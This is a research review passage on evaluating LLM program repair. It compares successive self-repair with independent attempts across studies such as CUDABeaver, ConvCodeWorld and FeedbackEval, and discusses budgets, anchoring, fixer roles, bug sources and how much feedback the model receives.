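Evaluators usually compare the two procedures at equal budgets, but the result can depend on whether they count programs or tokens. Suppose a program takes 300 tokens and the model writes a 200-token explanation of the fault before each repair. A first attempt and four repairs then take 2,300 tokens, while five independent attempts take 1,500. With 2,300 tokens, the model could make seven independent attempts. If each has a 0.2 chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 0.79. Repairs with r = 0.30 lead by 14 percentage points when each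 procedure produces five programs, but by only two when each has a budget of 2,300 tokens.

Counting calls changes the comparison if the model explains the fault in one call and fixes it in the next, because each repair then takes two calls. Counting money also includes the cost of input, which is longer for repairs because each prompt contains a failed program and its error. Counting time favors independent attempts because they can run in parallel. *SWE-Lego* (2026) compares different combinations of run length and number of runs that take equal time on SWE-bench Verified. Allowing more turns per run helped most when the number of turns was low, and after that the gains came mainly from adding parallel runs. A turn here is one step of work on a repair, so the result concerns how long to continue a run as much as whether to start over.

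*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compares methods at equal measured token use. The study took 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks and sampled 16 independent answers per question. Mirzaei computed the accuracy and token use of majority voting for eight numbers of answers between 1 and 16, and interpolated between them. This allowed each competing method to be compared with voting at the same token use, including the tokens the method used for criticism and reflection. No method was reliably better than voting. With a 7-billion-parameter model, two methods that repeatedly revise an answer scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than voting at equal token use. The models had no test results or other outside feedback, so the finding does not carry over directly to program repair.

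Mirzaei's experiment also shows that a method may use fewer attempts than it is allowed. In Reflexion, the model judges its own answer and tries again only if it judges the answer wrong. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged every answer correct, so its score came from single attempts even though the method allowed several rounds of reflection.

### Repair trees

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair with an equal number of independent attempts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. They organized the repairs as a tree. A model writes several initial programs and, if none passes, makes a fixed number of repairs to each, explaining the fault and writing a corrected program. Two initial programs with ten repairs each make 2 + 2 × 10 = 22 programs, so the baseline is the same model's pass@22 without repair.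 The researchers sampled all programs at a temperature of 0.8.

On 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of Python problems, whether GPT-4 benefited from repair depended on how attempts were split between initial programs and repairs. With ten initial programs and one repair each, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent attempts. With two initial programs and ten repairs each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 independent attempts. More initial programs make it more likely that at least one is close to correct, while ten repairs of the same program can all inherit its bad design.

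These trees do not test a long chain of repairs. Each repair is based on one initial program and its error, without access to the other repairs, so no program is more than one repair away from a fresh attempt. In CUDABeaver's loop, by contrast, the fifth attempt can build on four earlier ones.

Both repairs and fresh attempts succeeded less often on harder tasks, so difficulty did not consistently favor either procedure. GPT-4's repairs passed 28.8 percent of the time on introductory APPS problems and 8.6 percent on competition problems. Better explanations of the faults made repair more successful. Olausson and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they counted tokens instead of programs. Repair became somewhat less useful, however, when the model worked on one initial program at a time.

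### Tests with newer models

Arimbur repeated the comparison for four newer models on the 164 HumanEval problems, with up to five attempts for each:

| Model | Repair: solved | Repair: tokens | Independent: solved | Independent: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
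| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair becomes more competitive as models become more capable. The experiment cannot establish this, because the repairs ran at a temperature of 0 and the independent attempts at 0.8. Arimbur acknowledges the problem and notes that a controlled study would also need repairs at a higher temperature. The differences are also small. Llama 3.3 70B solved four more problems with repair than with independent attempts, but its first-attempt score varied by more than that, from 81.1 to 84.1 percent, across three runs with the same initial prompt at temperature 0.

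The token comparison also gives repair an advantage, because a repair run stopped once a program passed, while independent sampling used five programs per problem. Llama 3.3 70B usually solves these problems on the first attempt, so independent sampling would have used far fewer tokens if it had also stopped after a pass.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, removed the temperature difference. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote one program for 378 short Python tasks and had up to eight retries after a failure, all at a temperature of 0.8. Only the content of the retry prompt varied:

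| What the model saw at each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Also the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Also the failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |

The smaller models did better when they did not see their failed programs, and the differences at 7B were small enough to be due to chance. Independent attempts also used the fewest output tokens at every size. Repair with test output raised the 1.5B model's score by 12.2 points over no retries, which would look like a success without the comparison to independent retries. The same problem affects Arimbur's wider finding that repair improved seven models by 4.9 to 30.0 points over their first attempts, because some of those gains would have come from any further attempts.

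Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, the tendency to make small edits to a program instead of rethinking it. When the previous program was in the prompt, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14 percent when it was not. In a separate experiment, adding solutions to other tasks to the prompt had no measurable effect, so extra code in the prompt does not explain the loss. Anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is good. Across two model families, the penalty for including the failed program fell from 13.8 points for the model with the weakest first attempts to 1.9 for the one with the strongest. Verma's results are therefore good evidence against repair for small models, but weak evidence about today's leading ones.

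*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in stronger models. On 167 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, independent attempts beat successive ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two models derived from DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt included earlier solutions, all three models wrote solutions that were more alike, and Gemini reasoned less. Longer prompts were not the main cause of the gap, since Gemini's accuracy stayed about the same when 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code preceded the problem.

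Successive repairs trailed partly because they relied on errors from visible tests, so a run had to stop once its program passed those tests, even if it would fail the hidden ones. When Gu and colleagues also supplied errors from the hidden tests, successive repairs caught up with independent attempts for Gemini and the larger DeepSeek model, but not for the smaller DeepSeek model. They note that such feedback may be unavailable in practice.

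### GPU programs and mixed budgets

Repair did better than independent attempts in two studies of GPU programs. *KernelBench* compares ten independent attempts with ten successive ones for two models at three levels of difficulty. A task counts as solved if a program is correct and faster than the standard PyTorch version. Repair scored higher in five of the six cases. In the sixth, DeepSeek-V3 solved 14 percent of tasks with independent attempts and at most 7 percent with repair.

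This count favors repair because it compares the best of three feedback settings in each case with a single result for independent attempts. With any one feedback setting used throughout, repair was ahead in at most four cases. It was ahead in one when the model saw its previous program without test results.

*Kevin* (2025) compares three ways to divide a budget of 128 programs per task on 100 KernelBench tasks. The table gives the share of tasks with a correct program and, after the slash, the speed of the best program relative to PyTorch, with unsolved tasks counted as zero. QwQ-32B is the base model, and the other two models were trained from it with reinforcement learning.

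| Use of the 128 programs | QwQ-32B | Trained on single attempts | Trained on successive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 runs of 1 program | 54% / 0.42 | 73% / 0.70 | 76% / 0.65 |
| 32 runs of 4 programs | 52% / 0.47 | 79% / 0.81 | 83% / 1.02 |
| 16 runs of 8 programs | 57% / 0.53 | 82% / 0.85 | 82% / 1.10 |

Longer runs led all three models to write faster programs, but their effect on correctness was smaller and less consistent. This makes sense because later attempts can still speed up a program that is already correct. Every setting kept at least 16 independent starts, so the results support adding repairs to a varied set of first attempts but provide little evidence about a single chain of repairs.

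An evaluator can also switch from repairs to a fresh start partway through a task. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes how repairs rapidly become less effective from one attempt to the next. Its proposed method estimates when further repair is no longer worthwhile for a given model, then clears the conversation and restarts from the task description. The total stays at six attempts, so fresh starts replace repairs instead of adding to them.

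### CUDABeaver's comparison

Li and colleagues gave each fixer up to five attempts per task under both procedures:

| Fixer | Independent attempts | Successive repairs | Gain from repair (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.1% | 23.0% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.6% | 19.2% | +5.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.9% | 10.3% | +1.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.2% | 12.7% | +0.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 22.1% | 21.6% | −0.5 |
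| Kimi-k2.6 | 21.1% | 18.8% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.7% | 29.1% | −5.6 |

Li and colleagues count four fixers as better with repair, two as better with independent attempts and Gemma as unchanged. This count depends on very small differences. GLM-4.7 counts as better with repair because of a single task, while Gemma also differs by one task but counts as unchanged. With 213 tasks, chance could explain most of the differences, possibly even those of 5.6 points. It is less likely to explain the 9.9-point difference for Qwen3.6-Plus. The choice of procedure also changes the order of fixers in the middle of the ranking.

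Li and colleagues describe the two procedures as having the same budget of five calls, but the repair loop ends early on stagnation, which they define by four signals:

| Signal | Condition | Earliest possible attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate code | The program is identical to the previous attempt | 2 |
| Code cycle | The program is identical to an older attempt | 3 |
| No progress | The type of error and the main error message are the same three times in a row | 3 |
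| Category oscillation | The type of error has changed at least three times in the last five attempts | 4 |

At least one signal fired on 85.4 percent of GPT-5.4's failed tasks and on 98.4 to 99.4 percent of failed tasks for each of the other five fixers with published figures. The most common signal was lack of progress for four of these six fixers and duplicate code for the other two, Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.7. Duplicate code ended the loop on about half of those two models' failed tasks. A loop that ends with a duplicate at the second attempt leaves three attempts unused. Across the whole evaluation, seven fixers made 3,970 attempts, an average of fewer than three per task, but that average includes loops that ended because a program passed.

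Stopping early could have lowered the repair scores, because some of the abandoned loops might have succeeded later. Li and colleagues checked other thresholds for the signals on the recorded runs, but the records don't include what a stopped loop would have done next. Arimbur's repair loops had no early-stopping rule, and their third and fourth repairs raised HumanEval scores by 0.6 to 3.6 points. A similar loss in CUDABeaver would be small, but most of the differences in the table are also small.

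The repair loops may also have ended early when a program was correct but slow. The software that classifies each attempt has no category for such programs, and none of the feedback messages includes a request for more speed. A correct program therefore seems to have ended the loop even if it later missed the speed threshold. If the independent attempts continued after such a program, they had more chances to produce a fast one. This could help explain why GPT-5.4 scored lower with repair, since many of its correct programs were too slow to count.

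Temperature is a more serious problem for interpreting the largest difference, Qwen3.6-Plus's 9.9-point advantage with repair. The repair loops ran at 0.7 and the independent attempts at 1.0. At 0.7, the model solved 15.5 percent of the tasks on its first attempt, before any repair. With five independent attempts at 1.0, it solved only 13.1 percent. Five attempts from the same prompt should solve more tasks than one, so something other than the lack of repair, most likely the higher temperature, must have lowered the second score. Crediting the advantage to repair would require running both procedures at the same temperature and letting every unsuccessful loop use all five attempts.

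## Which model repairs, and whose bug it repairs

In most of the repair experiments above, the same model wrote the program, explained the failure (if the experiment included an explanation), and attempted the repair. An evaluator can also split the roles of author, explainer and fixer among different models. A score that doesn't separate these roles can then credit one model with another's work.

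Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, had DeepSeek-Coder-33B write programs for a set of Python tasks, of which it solved 29.5 percent alone. Two rounds of repair by a 7-billion-parameter model raised the pass rate to 36.2 percent. When a version of the same small model with extra training in repair made the repairs instead, the pass rate was 43.3 percent. That figure measures the combined performance of the two models.

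The score also depends on which model writes the explanation. In *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-70B solved 45.4 percent of tasks without help, 62.1 percent after one explanation it had written itself, and 65.1 percent after one by GPT-4o. Both models had seen the correct solution before writing their explanations, which probably accounts for most of the gain.

### Why a combined score hides debugging ability

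When models repair their own first drafts, the better writer is left with the harder failures. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the first program | 80 | 50 |
| Hard failures repaired | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Easier failures repaired | none to repair | 18 of 30 |
| Share of failures repaired | 25% | 44% |
| Solved in total | 85 | 72 |

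Model A has the higher total because it writes better code on the first attempt. Model B repairs a larger share of its failures, but only because its failures include 30 easier tasks that A solved on the first attempt. On the 20 tasks that both failed, A repaired more. Neither the total nor the share of failures repaired shows which model is better at debugging.

A broken-start evaluation such as CUDABeaver removes these differences in the first draft. This is worth doing only if writing and debugging are separate abilities, and Choi and colleagues have evidence that they are. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, which raised its writing score from 21.7 to 31.8 percent, but its repair scores on four sets of bugs stayed the same or fell.

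A model given a broken program can still ignore most of it and write a new one instead of debugging it. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures this by inserting one to four single-line bugs into correct programs and asking models for minimal changes. Its precision score is roughly the share of changed lines that were needed, with a tolerance of two extra lines per bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 75.7 and 76.1 percent of programs, but their precision was 71.8 and 39.7 percent because GPT-5.1-Codex rewrote much more code than the bugs required. CUDABeaver would score a small fix and a rewrite the same if both were correct and fast enough, so its scores still partly reflect the ability to write new programs.

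### First repairs and later repairs

Li and colleagues split each fixer's total into two parts:

pass@k = pass@1 + (1 − pass@1) × debug rate

The debug rate is the share of initially failed tasks that the fixer then solves within k attempts. The formula holds by definition, since every solved task is solved either at the first attempt or later. GPT-5.4 solved 14.5 percent of tasks at the first attempt and 17.1 percent of the remaining 85.5 percent afterward. This adds 14.6 points and gives the reported total of 29.1 percent.

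In an ordinary code benchmark, pass@1 measures how often a model writes a correct program on its first attempt. In CUDABeaver the first attempt is a repair, so pass@1 measures how often a fixer succeeds on its first try when given a broken program and its error log. The debug rate measures recovery after a failed repair. Li and colleagues call fixers with a high pass@1 and a low debug rate "generation-strong", but this label fits benchmarks in which the model writes the first program.

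| Fixer | pass@1 | Debug rate | Points added after the first attempt | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.5% | 17.1% | 14.6 | 29.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 15.5% | 8.9% | 7.5 | 23.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 14.7% | 8.1% | 6.9 | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10.3% | 9.9% | 8.9 | 19.2% |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 13.6% | 6.0% | 5.2 | 18.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 7.5% | 5.6% | 5.2 | 12.7% |

GPT-5.4 leads only because of its later attempts. At the first attempt it was slightly behind Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemma. Qwen3.6-27B and Kimi-k2.6 solved nearly the same number of tasks in total, but Kimi solved about seven more at the first attempt and Qwen3.6-27B about eight more afterward. A developer who wants a single suggested patch would prefer Kimi, though differences of seven or eight tasks out of 213 could be due to chance.

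Li and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as the only fixer that recovers measurably from failed first attempts, because only its debug rate exceeds its pass@1. That test compares how often a model succeeds within up to four attempts at the harder tasks with how often it succeeds in one attempt at all tasks. Qwen3.6-27B's debug rate does not exceed its pass@1, yet almost half of its total comes from later attempts.

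Comparing fixers by debug rate also requires care, because each fixer's rate covers only the tasks it failed on its first attempt. This is a milder form of the problem in the invented example. The early-stopping rules can also lower the debug rate, but they cannot affect pass@1.

### Bugs by people and bugs by models

Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench to measure how much a fixer's score depends on where the bug came from. It has 127 test tasks in Python, each with four broken programs, so the description and tests stay the same while the bug changes. One program is a correct solution to which annotators made one to four small changes. Another is a wrong program by gpt-5-mini that annotators edited. The other two are unedited failed attempts at the task by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Every program runs but fails at least one test, and the fixer gets one attempt.

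The table gives the percentage of bugs repaired, first without and then with test output, meaning the failing tests and shortened error messages:

| Source of the bug | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with | Claude Sonnet, without | Claude Sonnet, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 67.7 | 67.7 | 76.4 | 81.1 |
| Model, edited by a human | 36.2 | 53.5 | 39.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 19.7 | 44.9 | 15.7 | 44.9 |
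| gpt-oss-20b | 17.3 | 50.4 | 13.4 | 44.9 |

Without test output, GPT-5.2 repaired more than two thirds of the human bugs and fewer than a fifth of the bugs from either small model. Test output didn't change its score on human bugs but raised its score by 25 points on Qwen's bugs and 33 points on gpt-oss-20b's. The gap between its scores on human and model bugs shrank from about 50 points to about 20.

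A likely reason is that the human bugs are in otherwise correct solutions, so the surrounding code shows what the program should do. A model's program may instead fail because the model misread the task. One task was to analyze the row sums of a table. Both small models added the numbers in the wrong direction, while the annotator did not change the sums but changed settings of the analysis and the plot. A repair model given only the same description may repeat the misreading, but a failing test can reveal what the description meant.

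This also limits what the comparison shows about human programmers. The annotators inserted their bugs on purpose, while the small models' bugs came from genuine attempts to write a correct program. The table therefore compares small faults in good programs with programs that were wrong from the start. Human programs that were wrong from the start might be just as hard to repair as the models'.

GPT-5.2 wrote correct programs from scratch for 46.5 percent of the same tasks. When it had no test output, it would have solved more tasks by discarding the small models' programs and starting again. The benchmark's repair prompt discourages this by asking for a solution reasonably close to the given program, and Verma's anchoring effect may lower the results further.

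The tasks a model can solve from scratch often differ from those on which it can repair a bug. Claude Sonnet wrote correct programs for 61 of the 127 tasks, but with test output, it failed to repair the human-edited model bug on 25 of those 61. It repaired the bug on 29 of the 66 tasks it could not solve from scratch. Two runs of the same procedure would also disagree on some tasks, so these counts overstate how distinct the two abilities are.

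### When a fixer repairs its own bug

Four of CUDABeaver's fixers also supplied bugs. Of the 213 broken programs, 85 came from Kimi (versions k2.5 and k2.6), 46 from GPT-5.4, 32 from Gemma and 12 from Qwen3.6-Plus. When a fixer repairs its own bug, Li and colleagues drop its fifth attempt. They count the broken program as the model's first attempt, so it gets five in total, like the other fixers. They call this rule a default and did not measure whether models have an advantage on their own bugs.

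The rule equalizes the number of programs each model writes for a task, but it probably doesn't make the comparison fairer. All fixers receive the same input, so the original author has no extra information. It may even start at a disadvantage, because its bug is in the corpus only if it failed the task, and the task may be hard for that model in particular. Taking away an attempt adds to any such disadvantage. Kimi loses an attempt most often, on up to 40 percent of the corpus, while Qwen3.6-27B supplied no bugs and always keeps five attempts. Part of the difference between their debug rates could come from this rule.

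Research on self-repair does not establish a head start either. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors, mostly in mathematics, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Fourteen open models without reasoning training were on average 64.5 percent less successful when the error was in their own answer. At that rate, a model that corrects 60 percent of the errors in a user's message would correct about 21 percent of the same errors in its own answer. This finding concerns where the error appears in the conversation, regardless of who made it. CUDABeaver puts the broken program in the prompt, so the handicap should not apply to the first repair.

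Twist and Zhang (2025), in *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, report a large gap in the same direction. Eight models repaired 42 to 61 percent of bugs that people had inserted into HumanEval solutions, but only 2 to 11 percent of their own failed programs on another set of tasks. Both the tasks and the kind of bug differed between the two sets. The models also saw neither the task description nor any test results, so a model that had misread a task had little chance of noticing. The models Arimbur tested, which received error messages, repaired their own failed programs far more often.

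BugSourceBench allows a cleaner comparison, because one of the models that wrote the buggy code was also tested at repairing it. When given test output, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B repaired 7.1 percent of its own bugs and 7.0 percent of gpt-oss-20b's on the same tasks. This suggests that having written the bug neither helped nor hurt, although a modest effect would be hard to detect at such low rates.

The rule probably changes CUDABeaver's scores little. Loops averaged fewer than three attempts, so many had ended before reaching a fifth attempt that the rule would drop. Li and colleagues could check this by also publishing scores that include the fifth attempts. They could look for a bias by comparing each fixer's results on its own bugs with its results on other models' bugs.

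### One model's conversations for every fixer

CUDABeaver gives every model the same starting point, but from the second attempt on, each model works from its own failed repairs. ConvCodeBench, which Han and colleagues built alongside the live benchmark ConvCodeWorld, keeps every round the same for all models.

In the live version, a model writes a program, receives feedback, and revises the program up to ten times. GPT-4o writes explanations for some of the feedback, which costs money and takes time. For the recorded version, Han and colleagues saved the conversations of one weak model, CodeLlama-7B. At each round, the model being tested receives CodeLlama's program from that round and the feedback on it, and writes the next version. That version is graded but not carried into the next round, which uses CodeLlama's next program instead. Because no round depends on the tested model's earlier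 answers, all rounds can run at once.

Han and colleagues chose to replay conversations from a weak model, CodeLlama-7B, so that there would be errors left to repair. With the fullest feedback, which included expert explanations, CodeLlama-7B had solved 55.2 percent of tasks after ten live rounds, compared with 92.5 percent for GPT-4. When they replayed GPT-4's conversations instead, with the same kinds of feedback, every fixer solved between 92.9 and 94.6 percent, including CodeLlama-7B at 93.6 percent. Most of CodeLlama-7B's new score came from GPT-4's programs, which were already correct or nearly so.

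The model ranking from CodeLlama's recorded conversations agreed well with the live ranking. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 across feedback settings and two scoring methods. Recorded conversations can therefore separate strong models from weak ones with few resources.

A high correlation over a wide range of models does not guarantee the right order among similar ones. These are the shares of tasks solved within ten rounds under the fullest feedback, for the four models that scored highest on the recordings:

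| Fixer | Live | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 92.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 88.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 84.7% |

The recordings reverse the live order of these four models, but their recorded scores are so close that the reversal may be due to chance. The recorded scores also differ from the live ones by uneven amounts, with GPT-4-0613 losing more than nine points and GPT-4o less than two.

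The recordings also leave out part of what live repair tests, because a model never has to continue from its own earlier repair, good or bad. The correlations show that this omission had little effect on the overall ranking of these models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The two versions may still measure different abilities, and their rankings might not agree for newer models that differ mainly in how they recover from mistakes.

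### Being told where the fault is

Debugging requires both finding a fault and correcting it, and some protocols give the model the fault's location. Suppose model X finds 90 percent of faults and can correct 40 percent of those it finds, while model Y finds 60 percent and can correct 50 percent of those. If each model has to find the fault itself, X repairs 36 percent of programs and Y repairs 30 percent. If the evaluator supplies the location and the correction rates stay the same, X repairs 40 percent and Y repairs 50 percent.

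Benchmarks often leave evaluators to choose how a repair system finds the fault. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined ten experimental settings from seven studies. Seven of the settings used Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects. In five of those, the evaluators gave the system the fault's true location. In another, a statistical tool ranked suspicious locations, and in the last the system had to search the project itself. These counts show that two repair rates on Defects4J can refer to different tasks, but not how common each practice is, because Dai and colleagues selected the studies for variety.

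CUDABeaver lies between these extremes. The fixer may edit only one file per task, so it has no project to search, but it must still find the fault in a program of 20 to 450 lines. When a program does not compile, the error log often includes the line where the compiler stopped, but it may not show what the program should do instead. When speed did not count, GPT-5.4 repaired 47.5 percent of the programs that did not compile, compared with 60.0 percent of those that ran but gave wrong results.

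## What the model is told after a failure

After a failed attempt, an evaluator can tell the model where the fault is, along with other information. Feedback richness is the total amount of this information, from none to a full diagnosis with repair instructions. Richer feedback usually raises scores, but some models do worse with it. The richest feedback can also contain so much of the solution that the score no longer measures debugging.

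### A ladder of feedback

In the earlier example of a function that converts a duration into minutes, the model's second version treats any text without a space as minutes. It returns 2 for "2h", where 120 is correct, and it also fails on an empty text. An evaluator could respond in six ways, listed roughly from least to most informative:

| Feedback | Message to the model | Place of the fault | Cure |
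|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same request again | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pass or fail | The program is wrong | Somewhere in the program | Unknown |
| Compiler message | No errors found | Unknown for this bug | Unknown |
| Failing test | "2h" gave 2, expected 120 | An input that triggers it, but not the line | The right result for one input |
| Structured diagnosis | Location: the branch for texts without a space; observed: 2; expected: 120 | The branch | The right result for one input |
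| Expert advice | Check whether h or m follows the number, multiply hours by 60, and return 0 for an empty text | The branch, and a second fault that the failing test missed | The changes to make |

How much each kind of feedback helps depends on the bug. A compiler message is useless for this bug because the program is valid code, but it would give the line of a missing bracket. Advice can be wrong, which makes it less reliable than the other kinds of feedback, such as test results, which are facts about the program.

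### Nine combinations in ConvCodeWorld

Han and colleagues systematically varied feedback in ConvCodeWorld, a benchmark of 1,140 Python tasks and the live counterpart of the recorded benchmark ConvCodeBench. Models always receive compiler output. The evaluator can add results from the first three tests or from all tests (5.6 per task on average), and comments from GPT-4o playing a novice or an expert. Test results and comments can each be left out, so there are nine combinations. The novice mostly restates the errors in plain words, while the expert compares the program with the correct solution.

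The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within ten revisions:

| Feedback besides compiler output | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen1.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 50.8 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| Three tests | 60.3 | 60.5 | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| All tests | 70.5 | 67.6 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| Novice | 46.0 | 50.8 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| Novice, three tests | 61.9 | 60.8 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Novice, all tests | 72.5 | 69.6 | 48.2 | 54.3 |
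| Expert | 89.7 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 75.9 |
| Expert, three tests | 91.1 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 61.8 |
| Expert, all tests | 92.5 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 57.1 |

GPT-4 solved 46.0 percent of the tasks with its first program, and ten rounds of compiler output did not raise that score. Python's compiler catches few errors before a program runs, and the first programs from even the weakest model, CodeLlama-7B, all compiled. GPT-4's score rose to 92.5 percent mainly because of the expert's comments, which alone brought it to 89.7 percent.

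The rise from 46.0 to 92.5 percent somewhat overstates the effect of feedback. Han and colleagues ran these models at a temperature of 0, where a model given no new information tends to write the same program again. The 46.0 percent score is therefore close to a single-attempt score, while the 92.5 percent score reflects up to eleven different programs. Independent attempts at a higher temperature would probably have closed part of the gap, but the experiment did not include them.

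DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained only about two points from test results. It gained another 11 when the novice restated the results in words, so it may have had trouble reading raw test output. GPT-4 gained 24.5 points from the raw results of all tests and only two more from the novice. GPT-4o may also have added its own diagnosis to the novice's comments, which would help a weak model most.

Qwen1.5-32B did worse with more information. It scored 75.9 percent with expert comments alone, 61.8 percent with three tests added and 57.1 percent with all the tests added. Han and colleagues suggest that several kinds of feedback at once distract smaller models, since the larger Qwen1.5-72B improved from 84.4 to 87.2 percent under the same change. But size alone can't explain the drop, because Llama-3.1-8B, which is much smaller than either, also improved, from 80.9 to 83.7 percent.

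The choice of feedback can also determine whether a training method appears to work. ReflectionCoder-DS-33B is a version of DeepSeek-Coder-33B trained to revise programs using all tests and novice comments. It scored slightly higher than the original model with that feedback (57.2 versus 56.6 percent), but lower with expert comments alone (81.4 versus 85.4 percent). Similarly, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored five points higher than its base model when both received the results of all tests, but almost three points lower when both also received expert comments.

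### Good and bad advice

ConvCodeWorld's expert has seen the correct program. Olausson and colleagues tested what better explanations can do when people write them. They took 40 failed programs by GPT-4 and had two of their 16 participants explain the fault in each. GPT-4 also wrote two explanations per program, and then attempted 25 repairs from every explanation. The table shows how many of these repairs passed the tests:

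| Difficulty of the task | GPT-4's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The same model made all the repairs, so the difference comes from the explanations. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with seven of the participants' 80. Some of the participants' explanations expressed uncertainty, but none of GPT-4's did. Only two of the participants' explanations contained code or pseudocode beyond single statements, so the participants were not simply writing the repair for the model.

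A stronger model can also supply a better explanation of what went wrong. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained the faults in Code Llama's code, or GPT-4 explained those in GPT-3.5's, repair outperformed both self-repair and independent attempts at every budget tested. Weak self-repair may therefore be due more to poor diagnosis than to an inability to fix the code.

### FeedbackEval and its replication

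Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, compared six kinds of feedback on 572 broken Python programs. The tasks come from HumanEval, from CoderEval, whose functions belong to larger projects, and from SWE-bench Verified. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had one attempt at each repair. The table gives the average percentage repaired:

| Feedback | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified | All |
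|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 90.7 | 43.7 | 56.4 | 63.6 |
| Adviser with the solution | 89.0 | 41.1 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Test results | 85.9 | 40.4 | 47.6 | 57.9 |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 79.6 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 53.1 |
| Compiler-style checks | 81.4 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 49.2 |
| Adviser without the solution | 72.1 | 30.9 | 43.4 | 48.8 |

Models did better overall with the bare verdict than with two kinds of feedback that contained far more text. The compiler-style messages came from pylint, which inspects code without running it and also reports style problems, so many of the messages may have had nothing to do with the failure. GPT-4o-mini served as both advisers, and its advice without the solution often misled the models.

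One bug in the benchmark, a function call with too many arguments, illustrates the differences. The test output included the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. The compiler-style check reported unused arguments, which led to an incomplete repair. The adviser without the solution made several suggestions about encryption keys, and the model added error handling but didn't fix the faulty call. The adviser with the solution identified the call, and the repair succeeded.

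Further attempts can help more with one kind of feedback than with another. On CoderEval, GPT-4o's first repairs succeeded 38.9 percent of the time with the informed adviser and 30.3 percent with compiler-style checks. After three rounds the figures were 51.6 and 35.6 percent, so the gap grew from about nine points to 16.

Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated part of the study. They used its first version, which had 394 tasks and four kinds of feedback, and tested two of the five models:

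| Feedback | GPT-4o: original | GPT-4o: repeated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 61.7% | 60.4% | 65.0% | 66.6% |
| Bare verdict | 58.2% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Compiler-style checks | 55.6% | 54.1% | 58.9% | 55.9% |
| Simulated human | 50.1% | 50.2% | 55.8% | 56.0% |

In the replication, test results again ranked first and the bare verdict second. The replication reused the original broken programs and feedback messages, so it confirms that the scores are repeatable but does not test whether other messages of the same kind would have the same effect. Smaller differences did not replicate. In the original, removing the task description from the prompt lowered Claude's score on a sample of 100 programs from 52.6 to 48.5 percent. In the replication, the same change raised it from 49.5 to 51.6 percent.

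Lalonde and colleagues then tested 50 Java programs that compiled but gave wrong results. GPT-4o-mini repaired 43 when told only that the program was wrong, 41 when given test results and 37 when given simulated human comments. None of the pairwise differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini had also inserted the bugs, which may have made them easy for it to repair.

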